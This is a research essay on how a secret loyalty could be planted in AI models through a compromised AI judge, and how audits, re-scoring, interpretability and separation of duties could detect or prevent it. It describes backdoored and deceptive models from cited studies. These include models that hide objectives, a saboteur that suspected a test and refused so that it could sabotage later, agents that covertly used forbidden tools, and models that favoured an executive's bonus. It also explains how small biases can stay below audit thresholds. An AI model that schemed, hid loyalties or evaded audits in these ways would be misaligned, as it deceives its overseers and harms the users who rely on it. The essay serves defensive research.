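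Planning for several model generations doesn't necessarily make the judge a better target than direct fine-tuning. An attacker who cares about only one release gains little from a judge that can renew the loyalty. One who wants to influence several generations would want to compromise whatever the developer is least likely to replace. That could be the judge, but it could just as well be an old fine-tuning dataset or the constitution.

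## How could a compromised judge or a hidden loyalty be detected?

An auditor can test a judge by giving it any two texts and seeing which it scores higher, or by having another judge grade the same training answers and comparing the scores. A finished policy is harder to test because its loyalty may affect only conversations that nobody thinks to try.

### Changing only the name

In a matched-principal test of a judge, the auditor takes an answer that recommends Tessaly's pumps, makes a copy with a rival's name in place of Tessaly's, and asks the judge to choose between the two. The auditor repeats this with many answers and many rivals, putting Tessaly's version first half the time. A judge with no preference should choose Tessaly in about 50% of pairs. Over 1,000 pairs, that figure has a standard error of

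$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{1000}} \approx 0.016,$$

or 1.6 percentage points. A fair judge would land more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%, or about 3 points, only one time in twenty.

An auditor who doesn't suspect Tessaly in particular has to test a list of names. With 200 names, a 5% error rate would produce about ten false alarms even if the judge were fair to everyone. Auditors usually correct for this by dividing the 5% by the number of names.

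| Names tested | Standard errors needed | Deviation from 50% needed | Comparisons, at 1,000 per name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 3.1 points | 1,000 |
| 25 | 3.09 | 4.9 points | 25,000 |
| 200 | 3.66 | 5.8 points | 200,000 |
| 2,000 | 4.21 | 6.7 points | 2,000,000 |

Testing a longer list of names therefore takes a lot more computing but reduces sensitivity only a little. The audit still misses a bias exactly at the threshold half the time. If Tessaly's true win rate with the judge were 55%, a single round with 200 names would detect the bias only about 30% of the time. Retesting the ten names with the highest win rates on 2,000 fresh pairs each would raise that chance to nearly 90%, with 10% more comparisons.

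The two texts in a matched pair are equally good, so every pair is a near-tie. A judge that decided every near-tie in Tessaly's favor would choose it every time, and a few dozen pairs would reveal the bias. Real judges are noisier. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four open-weight families compare answers, and swapping the order of the two answers reversed the choice in 55.4% of cases. If position determined the choice in nine pairs out of ten, and the name always tipped the rest to Tessaly, Tessaly would still win only 55% of the pairs.

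When a judge grades one answer at a time, the auditor can compare the two grades directly. If the difference between matched grades had a standard deviation of half a point, 1,000 pairs would be enough to detect an average preference of about 0.03 points for a single name.

Interpreting the results is harder. A judge that has read about a firm's product recalls may reasonably mark it down, so with real companies, many of the 200 names will probably deviate from 50% even without tampering. The auditor can reduce this problem by writing the relevant facts into both versions in each pair, or by running the same pairs through an earlier copy of the judge. A preference for Tessaly that the earlier copy lacked would be much more suspicious than one that had always been there.

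### When the preference has a condition

Suppose the judge favours Tessaly only in tenders from public hospitals in one country, and one test pair in fifty meets that condition. Even if the judge chooses Tessaly in every such pair, Tessaly's overall win rate rises only from 50% to 51%, which is well within the noise.

Testing 200 names under each of 40 conditions would raise the threshold to only about 7 points, but it would take eight million comparisons. It would also depend on guessing the right condition, as with the policy.

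A better approach is to build the pairs from the training run's own prompts and answers. A condition that never occurs in the run can't do much harm through this route, and if one does occur, the auditor can copy real examples of it and change the names. This wouldn't catch a preference that passes through text with no names in it. Kim and Choi's check of a judge's scores is meant for that case.

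### Scoring the same answers twice

Another approach is to have a second judge rescore a random sample of the answers the first judge scored. The second judge should be built on a different base model and trained on different grades.

A model judge's overall rate of agreement with human reviewers is weak evidence about tampering, because honest judges also disagree with people. *ATOD* (2026), a benchmark for dialogue agents that carry out tasks, includes a manual check of 2,880 verdicts from a model judge. The human reader agreed with 94.0% of the verdicts overall, but with only 81.6% of those on whether an unprompted suggestion was beneficial. Judging whether a hospital got good advice about pumps is probably closer to judging whether a suggestion was beneficial.

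The test depends on the direction of the disagreements. Suppose two judges disagree on 180 of 1,000 comparisons between an answer recommending Tessaly and one recommending a rival. If neither judge has a special preference, the first should choose the Tessaly answer in about 90 of those disagreements, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{180}/2$, or 6.7. A split of 115 to 65 would be 3.7 standard deviations from even, just enough to pass the corrected threshold for 200 names, even though Tessaly's win rate would differ by only five points between the judges. The test is this sensitive because both judges score the same answers, so differences in quality between the answers cancel out.

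Comparing judges on the same answers also avoids mistaking quality for bias. If Tessaly wins 60% of its comparisons, it may simply have better bids. Awuni and colleagues had the same problem when measuring whether judges favour models from their own family. A common statistic for this correlated at 0.95 with the candidates' ability, so it mostly measured quality. Their corrected method holds the candidate fixed and compares how different judges assess it.

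The auditor doesn't need to know in advance whom the first judge might favour, because re-scoring can reveal this when the disagreements are grouped by every name that appears in the answers. But a random sample may contain hardly any answers about tenders, so the auditor should take extra answers from subjects where someone would gain from favouritism. The developer must also have kept the answers and scores, and a system that feeds scores straight into training may not save them by default.

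A monitor that reads the training text, like the one in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, would not detect this kind of bias. In the first batch, the policy writes the same answers whether the judge is honest or compromised, and only the scores differ. Later answers recommend Tessaly more often, but each one still looks like ordinary advice.

### Finding an objective in a finished model

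*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), is the best-known test of whether auditors can find a hidden objective in a trained policy. Marks's team trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams of researchers investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Marks and colleagues trained the model. It first learned from invented documents about 52 biases, such as a liking for recipes that contain chocolate. Marks and colleagues then used written examples and reinforcement learning to make the model act on the biases and hide its objective. They left five biases out of this later training to test whether the model had learned the general aim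 of pleasing reward models.

Marks and colleagues had some success by taking the model out of its usual role as the assistant. Something about the biases was revealed in 1.2% of samples when the model wrote the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4% when it completed a third-person description of an assistant behaving strangely.

Anthropic later gave the same challenge to AI agents. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent solved it 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The most useful tools were interpretability, which examines a model's internal activity, and searching the training data by meaning. These rates may overstate the agents' ability, because Anthropic had also used the challenge to develop them.

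The data search would be much less useful against a compromised judge, because it worked by finding the documents that taught the model its biases.

The replication, built on Llama 3.3 70B, was harder to expose from the outside. After training to resist questioning, it almost never revealed its objective, even when the questioner already knew it, and the two techniques that had worked on the original model failed. *Split Personality Training* (2026) similarly reports a 0% admission rate under direct questioning.

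Examining the model's internal activity worked better. Sheshadri and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks this activity into many features, and found one feature that was active when the model exploited several different biases. It also responded to chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor might not have known what it meant. *Diff Mining* (2026) instead compares the model's next-token predictions before and after training. The comparison turned up words such as "Kotlin" and "chocolate", which pointed to at least a third of the 52 biases.

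A developer looking for supplier bias could run this comparison on hospital tenders, using the policy before and after reinforcement learning, and might see Tessaly's name among the top words. The choice of text matters, because different collections revealed different biases. A slight preference learned from scores could also leave a much fainter trace than 52 biases taught through documents.

### How well do audits work across many models?

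Testing an audit on one model can't establish how reliable it is, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Another is giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while behaving normally with everyone else.

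The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards. It questioned each model with one set of tools at a time and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An investigation counted as a success if any of the ten was right.

| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri, the automated auditor | 30.9% |
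| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Many varied openings that the model has to continue as its own answer | 51.6% |
| Many varied contexts in which the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Many varied texts to complete outside the chat format | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, another model writes the varied inputs. This made a large difference, since agents using the same techniques without that help did no better than with ordinary chat. Tools that examine the model's internals sometimes helped, but on average they did worse than the best tools that don't.

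Success depended heavily on how the model had learned its hidden behaviour. Averaged across tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest group, which had learned from documents about the behaviour, and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned from demonstrations and then received stronger training against confessing. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. None of the 56 models learned its behaviour from a judge's scores, so it is hard to say how detectable a policy trained that way would be. Such a policy would have read no description of its own loyalty, which suggests it would be closer to the hardest group.

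The researchers also tuned their tools on six behaviours that included the secret loyalty, so the tools may find it more easily than an unfamiliar loyalty. The results for the model that flattered Anthropic researchers are encouraging. The investigator rarely found this behaviour through chat, but when it had the model write user messages, many of the imagined users said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The same method might expose a loyalty that has an activation condition, if the model tends to imagine users who meet the condition.

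In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditing agent looked for biases planted in models that answer medical questions. Without access to a model's internals, the agent was better at finding biases that the model mentioned more often in its written reasoning (a strong correlation of 0.79). A slight preference for Tessaly might never appear in that reasoning, and training that penalises visible bias can teach a model to leave it out.

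Summaries and average scores can hide evidence that an audit has found. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three Claude models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human auditor working from its results correctly identified all five models within two hours. Petri's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged damning transcripts for the other two, but the averages obscured them. Favouritism in a few tenders would be even easier to miss, so someone should read the most suspicious conversations individually.

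This test was fairly easy because the saboteurs made no effort to hide. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), in which one team of auditors looked for deliberate underperformance in ten models, warns that such a game can't provide a reliable detection rate.

### Does one name carry special weight inside the model?

Interpretability methods could in principle find a hidden loyalty without first provoking the behaviour it causes. They have already had some success at finding concepts that a model avoids mentioning. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examined 21 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each trained to give clues about a secret word without ever using it. The method used no list of candidate words and looked for patterns of internal activity that appeared in the trained model but not in the original. In 17 of the 21 models, the secret word was among the four words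 closest to one of these patterns, and in 12 it was the closest.

Finding Tessaly's name this way would prove very little, because any model that reads tenders has to represent the bidders' names. The auditor needs to know whether Tessaly's name affects the decision more than other names do. To test this, the auditor could give the model the same tender under twenty different bidders' names, replace the model's internal representation of one bidder with that of another, and measure how much the recommendation changes. Tessaly would stand out if inserting its representation helped a bid far more than inserting any other bidder's.

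This would be more informative than changing the name in the text only if the special treatment left a trace even when the activation condition was absent, and it isn't clear that it would. A model that constantly looks for ways to help Tessaly presumably has to keep track of Tessaly's interests, but one that responds to a single trigger may have learned only to link the trigger to an action. Davidson's note for Forethought lists detecting a loyalty from a model's internals, without knowing its password, as an open research question.

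### Could the model recognise the test?

A loyal model that knows it is being audited could behave well until the audit ends. One of the saboteurs that Treutlein and colleagues trained came close to doing this. When asked to release a model without authorisation, it wrote in its reasoning, "Is this real or a test?" It noted that refusing might build trust and give it more freedom for sabotage later, and then it refused. The auditor could see this reasoning only because the model wrote it out.

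Making audits more realistic makes it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri real system prompts, tool definitions and code. Their measure of how well its transcripts pass for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. If 50% means that audits and real use are indistinguishable, a capable model could still often tell them apart. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) also added countermeasures against models that recognise tests.

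The problem is less serious for a judge. A judge that grades single answers is never shown both halves of a matched pair, and an auditor who mixes renamed answers into ordinary training traffic leaves few signs of a test. A maintainer who tampered with the judge is a bigger concern, because they probably know how the company tests judges and could adjust the bias until the judge passed. Davidson suggests that companies may need to keep some details of their audits secret for this reason. The list of names would be a sensible first choice.

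### When the auditor comes from the same source

Anthropic uses existing Claude models to monitor its AI agents and assess newly trained models. If a loyalty had spread through several of a company's models, the auditing model might overlook it or even protect it. Even an auditor that wasn't scheming could miss the loyalty if it had learned from the compromised judge's grades, because it might consider recommendations of Tessaly sound.

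Evidence on ordinary family bias is mixed. Awuni and colleagues found that judges from all four families favoured their own family's answers by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found no meaningful favouritism when judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google checked whether AI reviewers had detected errors planted in scientific papers, possibly because checking for a known error depends less on taste than choosing the better of two answers. If so, an auditor from the same family may be safer for narrow factual questions, such as whether an answer recommends Tessaly, than for deciding whether the recommendation was fair.

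Interpretability tools can also inherit blind spots from the models they are trained on. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles trained on a model that hides a concept can learn not to report that concept. A tool built on a clean model might therefore be a better check than one tailored to the suspected model.

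Companies can also audit each other. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two companies tested each other's public models for sycophancy and self-preservation, among other things. However, models from different companies can still share an origin if both companies trained their judges on grades from the same open-weight model.

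Banerjee and Aarne recommend exercises in which private security companies try to poison frontier models, which would show what existing audits miss. A developer could test an auditing model for blind spots in a similar way. It could train 25 copies of a judge, each to favor a different one of Banerjee's 25 high-priority principals equally strongly, then ask the auditing model to identify the preferences. If the auditor repeatedly found 24 and missed the same one, the developer would have good reason to investigate both the auditor and the principal it missed.

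## What would separation of duties prevent?

A developer can make a secret loyalty harder to install by dividing the work so that no single person or system can complete it alone. This practice, which security specialists call separation of duties, complements audits, which look for a loyalty after someone has had the chance to install it. Applied to AI feedback, it should stop most insiders who act alone, but it offers much less protection against an executive, a shared supplier, or an AI model that works on both sides of a division.

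### Two people for every change

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tells organisations to identify duties that should be split between different people and to set each person's access accordingly. For example, the staff who control access to a system shouldn't also control its audits. According to NIST, this reduces the risk of "malevolent activity without collusion". An attacker then has to recruit accomplices, but the rule doesn't stop people from agreeing to help.

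A stricter rule, dual authorisation, requires two authorised people to approve a sensitive command before it runs. NIST suggests rotating this duty, which makes it harder for two people to keep colluding.

Software companies apply the same idea to code. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for showing that nobody has tampered with a program on its way to the user. At the highest of the four levels in SLSA's Source track, two trusted people must agree to every change in protected code, and the author can be one of them. They have to approve the final version, so the author can't add anything after the review. The system that stores the code must also record who made each change, when, and under which controls.

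A judge doesn't fit this scheme perfectly, because SLSA requires that reviewers see a readable comparison of the old and new text, and no one can read a comparison of billions of weights. Reviewers would instead have to approve the judge's training data, code and instructions. An automated build system would then train the judge from exactly those materials and sign a record linking them to the finished weights.

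A colleague can't easily verify that record by repeating the training, because two runs of the same recipe usually produce slightly different weights. Banerjee and Aarne recommend research into repeatable training runs that outsiders could audit. For now the developer has to trust the build system, so no one should be able to alter it alone.

### Dividing six roles

Training with AI feedback involves at least six roles: writing the constitution, building the judge, choosing the prompts, training the policy, auditing, and approving release. These six roles form fifteen pairs, but seven divisions between roles matter most for preventing a secret loyalty.

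| Roles held by different people | What this blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution and judge | A maintainer who rewrites a principle so that the judge's bias looks like obedience to the rules | A slanted principle that an honest judge team applies faithfully |
| Judge and prompts | A maintainer who adds hospital tenders so that a biased judge has something to reward | A bias on subjects that the prompts already cover |
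| Judge and training | A maintainer who swaps in a different judge after approval | An altered judge that reviewers approved |
| Prompts and training | One person who adds written examples favouring Tessaly and then supplies tenders that reinforce them | Tampered examples that arrive from an outside supplier |
| Judge and audit | A maintainer who adjusts the bias until their own tests pass | A bias towards a name, or under a condition, that the auditors don't test |
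| Training and release | An engineer who releases a private, loyal copy of the policy | The official policy, if an earlier stage already made it loyal |
| Audit and release | A manager who signs off their own favourable audit | A manager who chooses the auditor |

Separating control of the judge from control of the prompts is probably the most valuable division against a compromised judge, because the judge can't reinforce favouritism on questions that don't appear in training. Keeping the judge's data separate from the policy's fine-tuning data also helps, since the name-promotion attacks in *Best-of-Venom* relied on corrupting both.

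None of these divisions protects against tampering that happened before it was introduced. SLSA's guarantees do not cover code that existed before an organisation turned on its controls, and the same should apply to judges. If someone altered a judge last year, the new system would still sign it. A developer would have to rebuild its existing judges from reviewed materials, or at least test them as if they came from an untrusted source.

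SLSA also ties each approval to a particular use, so using approved code elsewhere requires another review. The same rule would be sensible for judges. A developer short of time could easily take a judge that reviewers approved for grading poems and reuse it for procurement, even though reviewers may never have tested it on questions about suppliers.

### One researcher, two companies

Suppose a researcher who maintains a judge wants it to give Tessaly an extra fraction of a point. At the first company, one team holds all six roles. The researcher retrains the judge and describes the change as a fix for a known flaw, then adds more tenders to the prompt set, starts the run, tests the policy for supplier bias using a list of names that omits Tessaly, and recommends release. Colleagues might notice something, but none of them has to approve any of these steps, so one person can carry out the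 attack alone.

The second company has divided the work. Two people besides the author must approve any edit to the judge. At launch, an engineer on the training team checks the judge's hash against the approved one. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one weight produces a different string. During the run, an analyst on the audit team has an independent judge re-score a sample of the answers.

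The researcher now has several options, which require different numbers of people to keep quiet.

| The researcher's approach | People who must collude, including the researcher |
|---|---|
| Submit the altered judge, with both approvers understanding what it does | 4: the researcher, both approvers and the analyst |
| Get an honest judge approved and replace it before launch | 3: the researcher, the training engineer and the analyst |
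| Disguise the change so that both approvers miss it | 2: the researcher and the analyst |
| Disguise the change and keep the bias too small for re-scoring to find | 1: the researcher |

If each colleague had a 5% chance of agreeing to help and would otherwise report the researcher, the chance of recruiting two accomplices would be 1 in 400, and the chance of recruiting three would be 1 in 8,000. The 5% figure is invented, and a careful attacker would first approach the colleagues most likely to agree, but the example still shows why every extra accomplice is a serious obstacle for a junior employee.

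An attacker will look for the approach that needs the fewest people. Adding a third approver at the second company would achieve little while one engineer can switch off the launch check, so the company should require two approvals for changes to that check. NIST similarly says that organisations need to consider all their systems together when separating duties, because violations can span several of them.

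The last row of the table is the most troubling, because one person could again introduce the bias alone, even in the company that divides duties. How small the bias must be to escape detection depends on how many answers the analyst re-scores. In the earlier example, 1,000 comparisons were just enough to reveal a five-point difference in Tessaly's win rate, so a two-point difference would be missed. With 10,000 comparisons and the same rate of disagreement, the two judges would disagree on 1,800, and a two-point difference would split those 1,000 to 800. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{1800}/2$, or about 21, so the split would be 4.7 standard deviations from even and clearly detectable.

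The run may not contain 10,000 comparisons about pumps, but the analyst could have the policy write more answers to the same tenders, or test the judge directly on renamed bids. So re-scoring may not eliminate a small bias, but it limits how strong a bias can be while staying secret.

The hash check works better for a judge than for a policy. Banerjee and Aarne explain that a policy's weights change constantly during training, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with. A judge's weights usually stay the same throughout a run. The check should also cover the judge prompt and the constitution, because changing either can change the scores. The training system should repeat the check throughout the run in case someone replaces the judge after launch. A matching hash shows only that the judge is the approved one, so the check can't detect a bias that the approvers missed.

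### What researchers propose

Banerjee proposes letting only the alignment team edit the constitution, requiring several people to authorise each edit, and letting many employees read the text. The wide readership may be the most useful measure, because a manager who can pressure a small team will find it much harder to hide an odd sentence from hundreds of readers. Banerjee also suggests that each new flagship model combine methods from several teams, so that no single team controls all of post-training.

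Kwon and colleagues call for "zero-trust" control of access to the training pipeline, explicitly including access by executives. Under zero trust, a system checks every request and doesn't assume one is safe because of who sent it or where it came from. A chief executive who wanted to change a judge would have to go through the same review as a junior researcher.

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne set out four approaches that developers should combine. They would help unevenly against a compromised judge.

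Infrastructure security means protecting the weights, the data and the tools that process them, and it includes most separation of duties. Banerjee and Aarne want more than one person to authorise any change to datasets or data filters and any deployment of a new model. Someone independent should then verify that the deployed model matches the authorised version. Their discussion of filters applies especially well to judges, since both determine what a policy learns from. An attacker could replace a filter with a worse one or sabotage its development, so Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs and planted test samples that a working filter should catch.

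Data auditing involves filtering out tampered text and recording where data came from. Filtering does little against a compromised judge, because the judge plants no text, but records would be more useful. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to record which model produced each piece of synthetic data. A developer could also record which judge, prompt template and version of the constitution produced each score. If a judge later turned out to favour Tessaly, the developer would know which policies had learned from its scores.

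The third approach is to audit the finished model, and the last is AI control, which assumes that some secretly loyal models will get past the other defences and limits what they can do. The hospital might let its assistant summarise bids but not award contracts. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest buying models from several developers and having the models check each other's work, so that if one acts on a secret loyalty, another developer's model might catch it.

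### What Anthropic says it does

Efforts to secure AI models have focused mostly on theft. Banerjee and Aarne note that RAND, a research institute, has published a framework for protecting weights from thieves, but that no equivalent exists for integrity. Restricting access helps with both problems. But a researcher who alters a judge doesn't need to take anything out of the company, so alarms for large outgoing files won't detect the change.

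Anthropic's policy framework lists both the theft of a model's weights and their malicious, unauthorised modification as a "critical safety incident". It isn't clear that this definition would cover an altered judge. The weights of the model being trained would change during a run that the company had authorised, and the malicious change would be to the judge, which is a different model.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) addresses the training process more directly. By January 2027, the company wants to keep central records of all its critical development work and have AI systems search them for suspicious behaviour. One stated reason is to ensure that insiders, outside attackers or AI models haven't manipulated training. The company also aims to make its systems, including those used for training, much harder to compromise by July 2027.

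Anthropic now signs all tokens that travel between its internal systems, and this has caught one rare and harmless error. It has also built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) explains that the prototype is a response to attackers who might modify a model after training to serve their own goals. The same technique could perhaps prove that each verdict came from the approved judge, but it wouldn't reveal a bias the judge had before approval.

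Anthropic also used to routinely check a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards against Claude's constitution, which came closer to addressing the problem of a biased judge. In October 2026 it reported that these checks had found nothing that its existing reviews weren't already catching, and that a more recent check of training data had also found nothing.

This is mildly reassuring about crude tampering, but it is little evidence against a slight preference for one supplier. The goal was to find "egregious inconsistencies" that Claude itself could detect. An extra fraction of a point for Tessaly isn't egregious, and no single score would contradict the constitution. The plan also covered Anthropic's main models first and left the internal models used for evaluation, which are the most like a judge, until later.

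Anthropic has also changed its target for publishing edits to the constitution. Its February 2026 goal was to publish within 90 days of a relevant internal update. In July, in what it describes as a clarification, Anthropic started counting the 90 days from the deployment of a model trained on the new text. Customers could therefore use a model for up to 90 days before they could read the new text it was trained on.

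Under the same retired goal, one official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, could permit temporary internal use of a new model before its audit was complete, and was expected to do so in most cases. The company still had to finish the audit and seek a second approval within a reasonable time. In the meantime, employees could presumably use the unaudited model for research, which might include work on its successor.

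Anthropic understandably withholds some details of its protections from the public version of the roadmap. It shares the full version with its board, its Long-Term Benefit Trust and all full-time employees. Outsiders can't fully check how the company divides its work, but its staff are better placed to notice if practice falls short of the roadmap.

### When both approvers report to one person

An executive who appoints both approvers can defeat dual authorisation without breaking any rule. The table for the divided company would still list four people, but three of them might depend on the fourth for their jobs. The 1-in-8,000 estimate is based on each person deciding independently. If all three tend to do what they are told, the chance that they all agree could be close to the chance that one does.

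The approvers should therefore belong to parts of the company with different managers, and at least one should be able to report to the board without going through the chief executive. Even then, every reporting line inside a company ends with the same few people. An outside evaluator with a contract that the executive can't easily cancel would be a more independent check. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company and plans to publish a policy proposal on their funding, access and independence by December 2026.

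Executives sometimes have good reasons to override a control. NIST allows for this with an "audited override", which lets specified people bypass a control under conditions set in advance and leaves a record. When an executive uses the override, the record offers protection only if someone else keeps it and the executive's own staff can't edit it.

Separation of duties still adds witnesses. Someone who pushes a change past two approvers and an analyst creates three more people who may comply at the time but later tell a journalist or a regulator.

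Replacing the human approvers with AI systems would remove those witnesses and might not make the review more independent. *Loyalty Capture*, a paper from November 2026, tested eight models from eight developers in 5,757 trials. Models that reported to a chief executive cut long-term investment to raise short-term earnings when the executive's bonus was at stake. A placebo version with an irrelevant metric had no effect. The models often justified these choices without describing the bonus as a conflict of interest. The paper also found that telling models to disregard the bonus worked better than general disclosure or reminders about other stakeholders.

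These decisions were about company budgets, so the results may not extend to approving a judge. But they suggest that an AI approver could lean towards an executive even if no one trained it to be loyal. A developer that uses an AI approver should at least keep the executive out of its instructions.

### Approvals that nobody thinks about

Requiring two approvals gives little protection if neither person has read the change. SLSA's *Source integrity threats* places several ways that review can fail outside the framework's scope, including a reviewer who approves changes blindly, a malicious change that looks harmless, and two trusted people who collude. In SLSA, agreement between two trusted people stands in for the organisation's intent. SLSA can show that two people approved a judge, but not that either understood it.

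If two approvers each independently look closely at half of the changes, a quarter of the changes get no close look. The real share is probably higher, because each approver may assume the other has checked carefully. It would rise further wherever AI agents write changes faster than people can read them.

The developer could adapt the planted samples that Banerjee and Aarne recommend for filters. It would occasionally submit a judge with a known preference for an invented supplier and see whether the approvers noticed. If they caught three out of ten, the developer would have a rough estimate of how often the second approval stops a compromised judge. Approvers might also read more carefully if any change could be a test.

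It would help to show approvers a chart of how the new judge's grades differ from the old judge's for every company in the test set. Most people could spot a supplier bias in that chart, but few could spot it by scrolling through thousands of grades. The build system could produce the chart automatically, but the author of the change shouldn't be able to choose which companies appear.

### Two teams with the same model

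A second maintainer helps when the first is dishonest, but two honest maintainers who use the same model family can both miss a bias that came with the base model or its training data. Adding a judge from a second family helps with that kind of bias. It may also block preferences that pass through unrelated text, since Kim and Choi detected no such transfer between families. But one maintainer who controls the judges from both families can still bias both.

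In its advice on content filters, NIST counts two filters as independent only if they run on different code and different supporting libraries, such as image software from different vendors. The equivalent for judges would be different base models and different training grades. Two judges that both learned from gpt-oss-120b, as the ones at Meta did, would not meet the requirement for different grades, even if different companies had built them.

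Re-scoring can't reveal a bias that both judges share, so the analyst at the divided company needs to know where both came from. The hospital's second opinion would have the same weakness if two developers had relied on the same open-weight grader. A developer that records the origin of its grades can at least see when several of its judges come from one supplier.

### One AI system in several roles

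AI agents make these divisions harder to maintain, because one model can do many people's jobs. Claude already has a part in at least five of the six roles at Anthropic, though people still decide on releases. It contributes to the constitution, the prompts, the judging and the audits, and it led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026.

Five agents might each have a separate account restricted to its own task. If all five run on the same weights, they would share any loyalty those weights contain and could collude without communicating.

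As a model's share of the work grows, the chance that it leads both a change and the review of that change grows faster. If a model led 26% of tasks of every kind, assigned at random, it would lead both about 7% of the time. If its share rose to 80%, it would lead both 64% of the time. The actual work isn't assigned at random, and a developer could forbid a model to review its own changes. But the developer would have to adopt that rule deliberately and have a capable second model or enough people to do the reviews.

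Existing rules don't settle what counts as a separate reviewer. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, but it allows a "trusted robot" to merge changes without two-party review only if no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. A simple file-copying program might qualify, but a language model that follows an engineer's instructions probably wouldn't, because the engineer can influence what it does through those instructions.

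In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in US government programmes for detecting insiders who misuse their access. Most definitions refer to a person or personnel, so the programmes may not cover AI models with the same access. They recommend testing models in the setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously, and setting clear procedures for withdrawing their access. They also cite experiments in which models covertly used tools they were not allowed to use, which is a reason not to rely on an agent to respect the boundaries of its role.

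Monitoring has already failed at least once. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) lists the process failures that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 report. One involved unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, and another was direct training on misaligned behaviour during a production run. Neither sounds like an attack, but if such things can happen by accident, someone could plausibly make them happen on purpose.

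A developer could address much of this by changing how it counts authors and reviewers. An agent that takes instructions from an engineer should count as that engineer, and all agents running on the same weights should count as one reviewer. An edit that Claude wrote for a researcher and that two other copies of Claude approved would then count as having had no independent review. Adding a human approver from another team would provide independent review, and adding a model from another developer would give some protection against a loyalty within Claude.

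Separate accounts for agents are still worth having. NIST's rule of least privilege, which gives each user only the access a task requires, also applies to software acting on a user's behalf. If an outsider tricks one agent into misbehaving, narrow permissions limit the damage. They limit it much less when a secret loyalty is in the weights that all the agents share.

This will become more pressing if automation continues at its present pace. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large, top research teams as soon as early 2027. If a company's researchers mostly stopped writing and reviewing changes themselves, it would have very few people to divide those duties among.

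### What it costs

Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that companies avoid many of these measures because they reduce productivity. They also point out that dividing up knowledge gives more power to the few people who still understand the whole pipeline. Anthropic has been running workloads in prototype high-security environments to find out how much they would slow work down. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two. By October it planned to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments soon.

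The measures in the divided company take very different amounts of work. Checking a hash takes a computer a few minutes at most. Re-scoring also takes little computing. A run of 1,200 steps with 256 answers per step produces about 307,000 answers, so a second judge would have to score only about 3,000 to cover 1%. Human review takes most of the effort. If a team changes its judge twenty times a week and two approvers each spend half an hour on every change, they need 20 hours a week, or half of one full-time job. The delay may be a bigger problem than the hours, since a researcher who needs approval today might not get it until tomorrow.

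Requiring two approvals for everything would be unreasonable. Where every prompt has its own rubric, two people can properly review the template for writing the rubrics and leave the rubrics themselves to automated checks. Experiments on small models that no customer will use could skip the two approvals, provided their judges and data can't move into a production run without review.

Emergencies need a different rule because, as NIST warns, dual authorisation can be dangerous when safety requires an immediate response. If a judge suddenly starts rewarding harmful answers, any engineer on duty should be able to stop the run alone, but restarting it with a changed judge should take two people. Otherwise an attacker could evade review by presenting an alteration as an urgent fix. Someone at xAI has already evaded the company's code review to change Grok's prompt.

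A developer can introduce these controls gradually. SLSA (2025) discussed letting software producers claim two-party review as a separate property, before they meet all the other requirements of the level below it. An AI company could begin with hash checks and re-scoring, which hardly slow anyone down, and then add two-person review for judges and the constitution. These steps would make it much harder for the lone researcher to compromise the feedback, but would leave the harder problems of the executive and the shared supplier for later.
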